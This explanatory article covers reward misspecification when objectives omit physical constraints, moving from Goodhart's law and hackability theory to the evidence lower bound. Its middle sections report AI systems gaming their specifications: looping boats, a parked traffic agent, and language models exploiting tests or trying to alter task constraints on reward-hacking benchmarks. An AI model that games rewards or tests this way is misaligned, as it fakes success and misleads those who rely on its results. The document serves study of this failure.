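# Reward misspecification when an objective omits a physical constraint

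## What it means for an objective to omit a physical constraint

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the objective a designer gives an optimiser and what the designer wants. It often arises because the objective omits a physical requirement that every real solution must meet. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) describe a clear example in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They used a search program to arrange solar panels above a flat roof to collect the most energy in a day, and it soon returned designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Several panels hung unsupported in mid-air. The scoring simulator traced sunlight and shadow but did not account for weight, so it did not penalise floating panels, which let light pass underneath.

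The objective, J, is the score that an optimiser maximises (or minimises, if it measures an error). The feasible set, F, contains the solutions that satisfy every physical constraint, and X is the set that the optimiser actually searches. The designer wants the member of F with the highest J, but the optimiser returns the member of X with the highest J. An omitted constraint is a physical requirement that neither J nor the limits of X enforce. Brenner and colleagues capped the total panel area and stated in their prompt that any panel outside a fixed box would reduce the score to zero, but they did not enforce the requirement that panels be supported.

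Suppose the objective is J(x) = 6x − x², and x cannot physically exceed 2, perhaps because x is the load in tonnes on a beam that breaks above that. The slope of J, 6 − 2x, is zero at x = 3, so an optimiser without the limit returns x = 3, where J = 9. J is still rising at x = 2, so the best feasible design is x = 2, where J = 8. More generally, because the feasible set F lies inside the search space X, the highest score in X is never below the highest score in F. A designer who watches only the score will therefore mistake the violation for an improvement. The score of 9 is also unattainable, because the beam would break under three tonnes.

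If physics had required only x ≤ 5, omitting the constraint would have done no harm, because x = 3 already satisfies it. An omitted constraint does harm when it is binding, meaning that it excludes the solution the optimiser would otherwise choose. Every objective omits many physical constraints, and most of them never bind.

Much of the literature calls the optimiser an agent, whether it is a gradient routine that adjusts a number in small steps to raise the objective, an evolutionary search over shapes, or a language model that writes code. Brenner and colleagues used a language model, which read a program that generates panel geometry and proposed a modified version, which the simulator then scored. An agent in this sense needs no intentions, since calculus alone was enough to find x = 3.

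A language model may not supply the missing constraint unprompted, even if it was trained on a lot of physics. *OPTIAGENT* (2026), a paper on automated lens design, reports that general-purpose language models can define a four-element optical system and still propose parameters that nobody could manufacture. The paper uses this claim to motivate its own method, so the claim deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the floating panels.

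### Four kinds of physical constraint

Physical constraints come in at least four kinds, and they differ in what a person has to look at to see a breach.

The simplest physical constraints restrict a single quantity to allowed values, so checking that quantity is enough to detect a violation. For example, a concentration cannot be negative, and neither can the edge thickness of a lens, which *OPTIAGENT* lists among the strict conditions of optical design.

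Conservation laws tie several quantities together. In a sealed vessel, for example, all the carbon atoms that enter a reaction must still be there at the end, whatever compounds they end up in. The predicted amount of each compound can look reasonable even when the total carbon is wrong. A later run of the solar search violated a conservation law with stacked panels that collected the same light more than once.

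A symmetry specifies what must stay the same when the description changes. For example, an isolated molecule has the same energy in every orientation, but a formula fitted to measured energies might give one value when the molecule lies flat and another when it is upright. Either value could be right, but not both. Here the members of F are whole functions, so checking a single output can't show whether a function belongs to F.

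Other constraints determine whether a design can be built. A panel needs support, two lenses cannot occupy the same space, and a car needs clearance under its floor. These constraints are the hardest to specify completely because they depend on gravity, materials and manufacturing together, and no short list of equations covers them.

### Three overlapping terms

The vocabulary for this kind of failure comes mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and researchers call the objective a reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave an influential early definition of reward hacking, in which the designer's written objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. The paper presents reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the mechanism that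 computes its reward. It also treats reward hacking as one of two broad ways of ending up with the wrong objective function, the other being an objective that ignores harmful side effects.

Other names followed. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used the term "reward gaming" in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments from DeepMind, each with a measure of performance that the agent could not see. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author, later merged several collections of such cases into a public list of "specification gaming" examples. It had 30 entries when she posted it in April 2018 and around 60 by 2020, when DeepMind published its own account. Each loophole looks easy to close once someone has pointed it out, but the length of the list suggests that asking designers to take more care is not enough. The list is good evidence that these failures are varied, but it cannot show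 how often they happen, because contributors sent in cases that were striking and nobody counted the projects in which nothing went wrong.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one example, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. The algorithm did well at maximising the reward it was given, and someone who only wanted to test the algorithm would count the flipped block as a success.

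DeepMind uses "task specification" to cover the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. This breadth is useful for physical constraints, because the floating panels could be blamed either on a score that didn't penalize them or on a simulator without gravity. Brenner and colleagues' procedure allowed for either repair, and on DeepMind's reading both belong to the specification. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning researchers, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) separate agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, though they describe their categories as somewhat overlapping. An omitted physical constraint can fall into either category, depending on where the designer would have specified it.

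Some gamed rewards fall outside this subject because the behavior they reward is physically possible. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's points circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. The reward was misspecified, but the game's physics allowed the boat to circle, and the designers merely did not want it to. A floating panel is a different sort of failure because no such panel can exist.

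That difference makes physical constraints easier to judge objectively. Krakovna and colleagues concede that no objective test separates unwelcome tricks from welcome inventions, which lie on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, the AlphaGo move that surprised human Go experts. Whether a panel has support, however, is a question of fact, though someone still has to think to check.

Later definitions are more exact and compare how rewards rank outcomes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. J ranks x = 3 above x = 2 and the designer ranks them the other way round, so J is misspecified even before anything optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) offers what it describes as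 the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls two rewards hackable if some change of behaviour raises one and lowers the other, as moving from x = 2 to x = 3 does for J and the designer's true objective.

Skalse and colleagues also use a cleaning robot to show that leaving something out is not always harmful. Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change of plan can raise it while lowering the owner's total. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic, worth 1 to the owner, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2 together. The harm depends on the combined value of the omitted items relative to those that remain. A physical constraint tends to have a high relative value, because breaking it usually makes the design worthless.

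In the running example, J is misspecified. The answer x = 3 games the specification because it satisfies the literal objective but achieves nothing the designer intended. An optimiser that moves from x = 2 to x = 3 hacks the reward because the score rises from 8 to 9 while the beam breaks.

Actual usage is looser than this. Wang and colleagues list specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation as synonyms or near relatives of reward hacking. Including goal misgeneralisation seems too broad. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system whose abilities carry over to new situations but whose goal does not, which can happen even when the reward is right. Adding a missing constraint to the objective would not help such a system.

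Some recent papers classify these failures by when they occur. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and studies specification gaming in finished models, which exploit flaws in the tasks that users set them. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* similarly distinguishes exploiting a misspecified training reward from cheating on a task described in the prompt, and argues that either can occur without the other. The solar search doesn't fit neatly into either category. The search, as Brenner and colleagues describe it, altered programs and not the language model that wrote them. But it selected programs by their energy score, which played much the same role as a training reward.

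### Why designers leave constraints out

Designers mostly take physical constraints for granted. Amodei and colleagues observe that a designer who formalises "perform task X" often should have formalised the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Krakovna and colleagues write that the false assumptions built into a specification are usually not explicit, but "details that simply never occurred to the designer". The solar simulator came from a 2012 study by Bernardi and colleagues. The study's two reference designs, a flat panel and an open cube, both have a base that can rest on the roof. For shapes like these, calculating light alone is enough, and a test for support would not have changed any result. The omission became an error only when the search reached shapes that no person had designed.

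An objective may also omit a constraint because the full objective takes too much computation to evaluate for every candidate. Designers then score most candidates with an approximation, which Amodei and colleagues point out may omit exactly what the full objective would have penalised. In aerodynamic design, for example, a fast approximate model may replace a full simulation of the airflow. *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for optimising aerodynamic shapes, includes a car body with an extremely low drag coefficient of 0.065. The rear of the car had sunk until its ground clearance collapsed, yet the design passed every feasibility check. An automated review by a language model flagged possible exploitation of the approximate model and recommended a full flow simulation of the design and a new constraint on ground clearance.

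Only the simulation takes much computation. A clearance rule just compares two heights, so designers most likely left it out because no earlier candidate had violated it. Designers write down the constraints they have seen violated. If every beam tested had carried 1.5 tonnes or less, the records would contain no evidence of a limit at 2 tonnes, and neither a careful engineer nor a model fitted to those records would find it there.

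The same thing can happen several times in one project. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes five reward designs that produced five distinct exploits. The earliest design rewarded a proposed crystal for moving little under relaxation, a simulation in which the atoms settle towards lower energy. The generator produced structures that hardly moved but were energetically implausible, because the distance that atoms move carries no information about their energy. The researchers then replaced this reward, which had relied on small movements to imply plausible energy, with one based on energy.

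## Why stronger optimisation finds the omission

An omitted constraint that does not bind is harmless only while the objective stays the same. If the beam breaks above 4 tonnes instead of 2, the score 6x − x² still peaks safely at x = 3. But if heavier loads become more valuable and the score changes to 10x − x², the peak moves to x = 5, which exceeds the 4-tonne limit, so the omitted constraint now binds.

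### The shadow price of a limit

The shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which the best attainable score rises as the constraint loosens. If the limit is c tonnes and c is below 3, the score is still rising when x reaches the limit, so the best feasible design is x = c, with a score of 6c − c². The slope of this score is 6 − 2c, so at c = 2 the shadow price is 2 points per tonne. Raising the limit to 2.1 tonnes raises the best score from 8 to 8.19, close to the 8.2 expected from that price. The shadow price falls from 4 at a limit of 1 tonne to zero at 3 tonnes, and it stays at zero for every looser limit, including x ≤ 4.

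Lagrange's method gives the same number. It subtracts a penalty of λ points for each tonne above the limit, so the score becomes 6x − x² − λ(x − 2). The slope is then 6 − 2x − λ, which is zero at x = 2 only if λ = 2. A penalty of 1 point per tonne would move the optimum to 2.5 tonnes, and the beam would still break, so the shadow price matters to anyone setting a penalty.

If the designer omits the constraint, the shadow price is the rate at which the optimiser gains points as it starts to break it. That rate is 2 points per tonne at 2 tonnes and falls to zero at 3 tonnes, so the whole violation earns 1 point. Neither figure measures the damage, because a broken beam is worthless however little the optimiser gained by breaking it.

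The shadow price also applies only near one solution. Suppose the limit is x ≤ 4, and the score has one peak at x = 3 and a higher peak of 12 at x = 8, with a dip in between. Around x = 3 the limit has a shadow price of zero, so a designer who calculated it there would conclude that the limit could safely be left out. An optimiser that searched as far as x = 8 would then return that point, which violates the limit. The floating solar panels are probably closer to this case than to a slightly overloaded beam, since a panel either has a support or does not.

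### Weak and strong search

With two peaks, whether the constraint binds depends on the optimiser as well as the objective. A search that climbs in small steps from zero stops at x = 3 and returns a sound design, but one that samples the whole range finds x = 8.

A weak search can also, by luck, stop before it violates the omitted constraint. In the single-peak example with the 2-tonne limit, suppose an optimiser starts from zero and adds half a tonne at each step. After four steps it reaches 2 tonnes and a score of 8, and the beam holds, but two steps later the load is 3 tonnes, the score is 9 and the beam has broken. A designer who tested only the first four steps would have seen the score and the real value of the design rise together at every step.

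Random search shows the same effect in a form closer to real design problems. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 breaks the constraint and outscores every feasible design. A search that draws ten candidates at random and keeps the best has a 0.1 percent chance of returning a violation. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63 percent, and with 50,000 it is above 99 percent. Larger searches don't draw violations at a higher rate, and an inspector who checked a few dozen candidates at random would almost certainly find none. But the search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, so a single violation in the draw is enough to make the result infeasible.

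Skalse and colleagues describe the corresponding pattern in reinforcement learning, where the true reward first rises with the proxy (the stated reward used in its place) and then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. They also point out that learning algorithms often settle on behaviour well short of the best available, so improving the algorithm can suddenly produce a different kind of behaviour. In one case they cite, a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel and outscored earlier behaviour by so much that it broke the simulator.

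### Two variants of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind this. The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only selection for a high score. The causal mechanism involves interventions on the system, and the adversarial mechanism involves agents with their own goals.

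Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The measured score M equals the goal G plus a random error, so a candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and an error in its favour. If the goal and the error vary equally, a candidate that scores 10 points above average on M is, on average, only 5 points better on G. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is mild. The candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected G, and a designer who knows the typical size of the error can correct for it.

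In extremal Goodhart, by contrast, selection pushes the candidates into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. This variant fits an omitted constraint. J measures the value of the loaded beam exactly up to 2 tonnes and not at all beyond that. Discounting the score of 9 by some percentage would not help, because the candidate with the highest score is worthless.

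Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant in two. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs on either side of a threshold, as it does for the beam. In model insufficiency, the measure is a simplification that is accurate enough for ordinary cases, such as a low-order polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms are small. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes model insufficiency as an approximate model that omits factors which dominate the system's behaviour after optimisation. The solar simulator without gravity matches that description closely. An omitted constraint can be either subtype, depending on whether one looks at the physics, in which the beam snaps, or at the simulator, which leaves out weight.

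The essay *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart doesn't affect typical outputs, and it is harder to anticipate because it sets in sharply. Good results at moderate scores are therefore weak evidence of good results at high ones.

The harm from further optimisation depends on how the gap between goal and measure varies across candidates. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, and that long tails favour a Goodhart effect. An omitted constraint resembles a long-tailed case because the gap is zero for nearly every ordinary candidate and very large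 for a few. The resemblance is loose, since their result concerns the limit as optimisation continues, whereas the beam's score has a maximum.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a proxy could never mislead, however hard anyone optimised it. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward, and J₂(π) the same under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

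J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their main theorem concerns any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends on the current state and action, not on earlier history. It makes no other assumptions about how the environment responds to actions.

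A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore has a fixed direction in the space of those frequencies along which value increases fastest. If these directions differ even slightly between two reward functions, some small change in the frequencies raises value under one and lowers it under the other. If the directions are the same, the two reward functions rank policies identically.

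Suppose a controller can load the 2-tonne beam with 1, 2 or 3 tonnes. These loads score 5, 8 and 9 under J, but their true values are 5, 8 and 0. J and the true objective give the same average for any policy that never chooses 3 tonnes. If the controller chooses 3 tonnes one time in a hundred and 2 tonnes otherwise, the average J rises from 8 to 8.01 and the true average falls from 8 to 7.92. Agreement on the feasible set F therefore does not prevent reward hacking once the search can leave F, even slightly. If the designer removes the 3-tonne option, the two objectives coincide.

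The definition is strict enough to rule out harmless omissions as well. If the limit is raised to 4 tonnes and the controller can load 1, 3 or 5 tonnes, J awards 5, 9 and 5 points, while the true values are 5, 9 and 0. A policy that alternates between 3 and 5 tonnes averages 7 under J but has a true average of 4.5, while a policy that always loads 1 tonne earns 5 under both. J ranks the first policy higher although the second has the higher true value, so the pair of objectives is hackable. Yet the policy that maximises J always loads 3 tonnes, which is what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

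*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that comes closer to the idea of a binding constraint. By this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy splits its loads evenly between 1 and 2 tonnes, averaging 6.5 points. Maximising J yields a true value of 0 under the 2-tonne limit, so the proxy is hackable there, but it yields 9 under the 4-tonne limit, so the proxy is not hackable in that case.

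Skalse and colleagues prove that when the search is restricted to a finite list of policies, every reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. The corrected theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. The designer's proxy may still be hackable, as the loads of 2 and 3 tonnes alone show.

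*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also covers errors in a model of the environment. The solar simulator's failure is an example if it is attributed to the missing gravity and not to the score. The paper defines two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On large policy sets, such reversals are essentially unavoidable, as they are for rewards. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe approximate model. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of the guarantee holds, so a slightly wrong simulator may be safe for short-term planning.

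### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Designers usually respond to a violation by adding the missing rule. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that a designer can typically patch any particular failure after identifying it. But they argue that the possible failures are too numerous to list in advance, and they put a lower bound on the information a safe objective must contain. The bound applies when the objective judges outcomes rather than actions, as most engineering scores do, and the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy.

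The bound is the product of two factors. The first compares the true reward that counts as safe with roughly what an agent would earn by maximising an arbitrary objective (its average plus half a standard deviation). The second is the inverse of attainability, the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. Attainability matters because a designer who specifies one safe outcome must also specify what to do if that outcome is impossible. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01 and outcomes are attainable one time in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing, for illustration, that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

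For physical constraints, the theorem's assumptions matter more than its figures. It treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. But a single physical rule, such as "every panel needs a support", excludes an unlimited number of designs. A second theorem allows outcomes to fall into known groups with a shared reward, but it still treats the groups as independent. The result therefore gives little reason to think that conservation of energy is hard to specify. It is more relevant to requirements such as buildability, which no short list of rules can fully capture.

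Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from policies that do reasonably well without knowledge of the environment or the true reward, and let the agent depart from them only as far as an adjustable optimisation pressure allows. Under a mild condition, some proxy carrying very little information, combined with some positive pressure, does better than no optimisation. In the beam example, the right amount of pressure is four steps. The theorem proves that such a setting exists but gives no method for finding it, and the designer cannot tell from J alone that the fourth step is the place to stop.

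### Early experiments with larger agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic experiments on optimisation strength in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine misspecified proxies across four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID policy, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient. They then trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. The main test varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. Further tests varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

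In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as agents grew more capable, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some threshold. The clearest example is a motorway junction where the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the controlled car into traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car permanently on the slip road. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but average commute time also rose because the stopped car never arrived.

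Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three types.

| Type | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Same considerations, wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | Different quantities standing for the same concept | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 |
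| Scope | Right quantity, measured over too small an area | Speed measured only near the junction | 1 | 1 |

An omitted constraint has no obvious place in this scheme. One could call it misweighting with a weight of zero, or a fault of scope if the designer checks the constraint only in some places. The nearest case is a COVID proxy that counts health and economic costs but omits political cost. Pan and colleagues class this proxy as ontological. Larger networks optimising it imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it incurred a political cost that the proxy did not include. A physical constraint would probably produce a sharper drop, because political cost is a matter of degree, while an unsupported panel is impossible.

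These experiments also show that a good correlation between the proxy and the true reward does little to rule out reward hacking. The two correlated positively in most cases, and agents still hacked the proxy. J likewise correlates perfectly with the true value of the beam for loads up to 2 tonnes.

Pan and colleagues built the flawed proxies themselves, so the failure of five out of nine doesn't show how often real objectives fail. The insulin case counts as a failure only because they used the patient's expected costs as the true reward, though the larger networks did lower the patient's medical risk. Greater capability sometimes helped. In one version of Riverraid that rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the real game.

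### Capability and reward hacking in recent models

Pan and colleagues' networks learned about traffic and epidemics only from simulators. A large language model already encodes a good deal of information about what people usually want, which raises a serious objection. A more capable optimiser searches more thoroughly, but it may also infer the missing constraint, just as an engineer accounts for gravity even when the specification doesn't mention it.

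Wang and colleagues take the opposite view, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They argue that any reward compresses many human aims into a simple score, so behaviours of very different quality can earn the same score, and stronger optimisation pushes a model towards the easiest way of earning it. On this view, reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 support the hypothesis only in part.

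The best evidence for the objection is *SpecBench* (2026), which gives coding agents long tasks and compares their scores on visible and held-out tests. Strong and weak models all scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but the weaker models' scores dropped much more on the held-out ones. The benchmark treats the gap between the two scores as reward hacking, and this gap was smaller for more capable models, though even the strongest had one. *SpecBench* attributes the smaller gap to stronger models being better at inferring the intent behind the tests and the specification. That explanation is plausible, but a model that is better at programming would also do better on held-out tests, even if it inferred nothing about intent.

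Other results show no simple trend between capability and exploitation. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates ranging from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models also completed 86 and 88 percent of their tasks, while GPT-4o, an older and less successful model, exploited flaws in only 0.9 percent of cases. Differences in training may therefore matter more than capability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 also tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions. This differs from missing an unstated constraint, because the models were working against one that existed.

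*EvilGenie* (2025) reports that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less often as capability increased, but that o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems. These problems are the closest match to an omitted constraint, because their specifications leave something open, but the benchmark has only nine of them. *EvilGenie* also cannot rule out that hacking has moved to harder tasks instead of declining. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text-based games and found that the hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games, which gives that possibility some support. Explicit instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. If models hack mainly when a task is too hard to solve honestly, each new generation will look more honest than the last on a benchmark of fixed difficulty.

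*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that failed to infer what its designers wanted. The agent had to sort items into a hierarchy of clusters, and it found that making more and finer clusters raised its coherence score. Deep levels of the hierarchy ended up with one item each, which made the result unusable. The researchers had to limit the number of levels and add a measure of usability. Even then, none of the 15 runs met all three usability criteria, which suggests that the criteria conflicted and that the agent was not the only cause of the failure.

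Even if the model infers the missing constraint, that may not be enough, because a search often selects among the model's proposals by score alone. Suppose a language model understands that panels need support and proposes a floating one only once in a thousand attempts. If the search makes ten thousand attempts and keeps the highest-scoring proposal, it will almost certainly keep a floating panel. The model's understanding makes violations rarer among the proposals, but the selection step undoes much of that benefit. A model that knows the physics may also still propose violations often, as the unmanufacturable lenses in *OPTIAGENT* suggest.

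An experiment could settle much of this. Models of different ability would get the same design task, in which a physical constraint is known to bind but appears in neither the prompt nor the score, and a separate checker would count violations. A second group of runs would state the constraint, and a separate question would test whether each model knows it. The experimenters would also vary the number of candidates and adjust the difficulty to each model's ability. If more capable models violated the unstated constraint less often, even as the search grew, the objection would be largely right. If their advantage disappeared with a larger search or a harder task, selection pressure would matter more than understanding. The coding and game benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 do not settle the question, because their loopholes are in tests and rules, not physics.

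## How physics drops out of an evidence lower bound

An optimiser can search over beliefs as well as designs. In statistical modelling, each candidate is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, such as the concentration of a chemical in a sample. When an exact calculation would take too long, statisticians often use variational inference, which scores the candidates with the evidence lower bound (ELBO) and keeps the highest-scoring one. The ELBO can enforce a physical constraint exactly, but only if the modeller has written it into the model.

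### Building the bound

Let c be the unknown quantity and y the data. The prior, p(c), describes what the modeller believes about c before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(y | c), gives the probability of the data for each value of c. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the evidence, the probability that the whole model gives to the data:

p(y) = ∫ p(y | c) p(c) dc.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which describes what to believe about c after seeing the data:

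p(c | y) = p(y | c) p(c) / p(y).

The evidence is usually what makes the posterior hard to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting n observations into K clusters, where the evidence is a sum over Kⁿ possible assignments. With 2 clusters and 100 observations, that is more than 10³⁰ terms. Variational inference avoids the sum. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions, such as the normal distributions, and an optimiser adjusts a member of that family, the approximate posterior q(c), until it is as close as possible to the true posterior.

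The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(c) − log p(c)],

where E_q means the average over values of c drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To apply it to the posterior, take logarithms in Bayes' rule, which gives log p(c | y) = log p(y, c) − log p(y), where p(y, c) stands for the product p(y | c) p(c). Substituting this gives

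KL(q ‖ p(c | y)) = E_q[log q(c)] − E_q[log p(y, c)] + log p(y).

The last term comes out of the average because it does not depend on c. The other two terms, with their signs reversed, are the ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(y, c)] − E_q[log q(c)].

Rearranging gives the identity on which the method rests:

log p(y) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(c | y)).

The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence. The log evidence does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. Older derivations reach the bound through Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (2026) points out that the identity is stronger because it also gives the exact gap.

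The identity is easy to check in a case with two possible values. Suppose a trap holds either no atoms or one, with prior probability 0.5 each. A detector gives the observed reading with probability 0.2 if the trap is empty and 0.6 if it holds an atom. The evidence is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, and the posterior probability of an atom is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If q gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, the ELBO is 0.5 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.5 log(0.3/0.5) = −1.060 nats (natural-log units). The divergence of this q from the posterior is 0.144 nats, and the two add up to log 0.4 = −0.916. Changing q to 0.25 for an empty trap and 0.75 for an atom reduces the divergence to zero, so the ELBO equals the log evidence.

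Splitting log p(y, c) into log p(y | c) + log p(c) gives the ELBO in a second form:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(y | c)] − KL(q ‖ p(c)).

The first term is the expected fit, which is high when q gives high probability to values that explain the data well. The second term penalises q for differing from the prior. Physics can affect the bound only through the likelihood, the prior and the choice of family for q.

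### Where a constraint can enter

In a physical problem, the likelihood contains a forward model, G, which calculates what the instruments should read for each value of the unknown, c. Glyn-Davies, Vadeboncoeur and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on Variational Inference for Physics-Informed Deep Generative Modelling*, write the data as y = G(c) + noise, usually with normally distributed noise. They split G into a model of the physical process and a model of the measurement. If the process model solves the equations of heat flow, those equations are a hard constraint, because the model's predictions obey them for every value of c.

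That protection can disappear if a fitted approximation replaces the solver. *Solving Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Autoencoders* (Goh, Sheriffdeen and colleagues, 2019) compares scientific problems with the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate data by maximising an ELBO. The autoencoder has to learn the map from hidden quantities to data, whereas a scientist can often use a known physical model. A learned map may violate physical laws that its designers did not build in.

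The measurement model can also be wrong while the process model is right. Instruments often record a background signal even when the sample contains none of the chemical, and analysts subtract it. If they subtract too much, every reading is too low, and the process equations contain nothing to correct the error.

Some likelihoods limit the unknown by themselves. A Poisson distribution, which describes random counts, is defined only for rates that are not negative, so a likelihood built on it excludes negative rates. But a normal distribution can have any mean. If the noise is normal, the model y = c + noise gives the data an ordinary probability at c = −1, and the calculation produces no error even when c is a quantity that cannot physically be negative.

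The most direct way to constrain c is through the prior. In the atom trap, the prior gives zero probability to a count of −1. If q gives that count a probability of 0.01, the ELBO contains the term 0.01 × log(0/0.01), which is minus infinity, while its other terms are finite. In general, log p(c) is minus infinity wherever the prior density is zero, so its average under q is minus infinity if q puts any probability there, however small, and no improvement in fit can make up for it.

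Kucukelbir, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference*, write this as an explicit condition: the support of q, meaning the values to which it gives positive density, must lie inside the support of the posterior. (A footnote in their paper gives the divergence as minus infinity when q breaks the condition. The sign is a slip, since the divergence is plus infinity and the ELBO is minus infinity.)

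Modellers often choose priors that don't enforce physical constraints because they are convenient. Goh and colleagues recommend encoding known physical properties in the prior, but also describe the common assumption that every random variable is normal. A normal prior gives positive density to every negative number, however large its mean.

Software usually handles the support of q with a change of variable. For a positive quantity c, Kucukelbir and colleagues' method fits a normal distribution to ζ = log c and converts back with c = exp(ζ), correcting the density for the stretching this causes. The resulting q for c is log-normal and has no density below zero. Stan, the modelling language in which they implemented the method, also has transformations for upper and lower limits and for fractions that sum to one, which can express a simple conservation law. *On the Convergence of Black-Box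 Variational Inference* (2023) describes such transformations as standard in most modern modelling languages.

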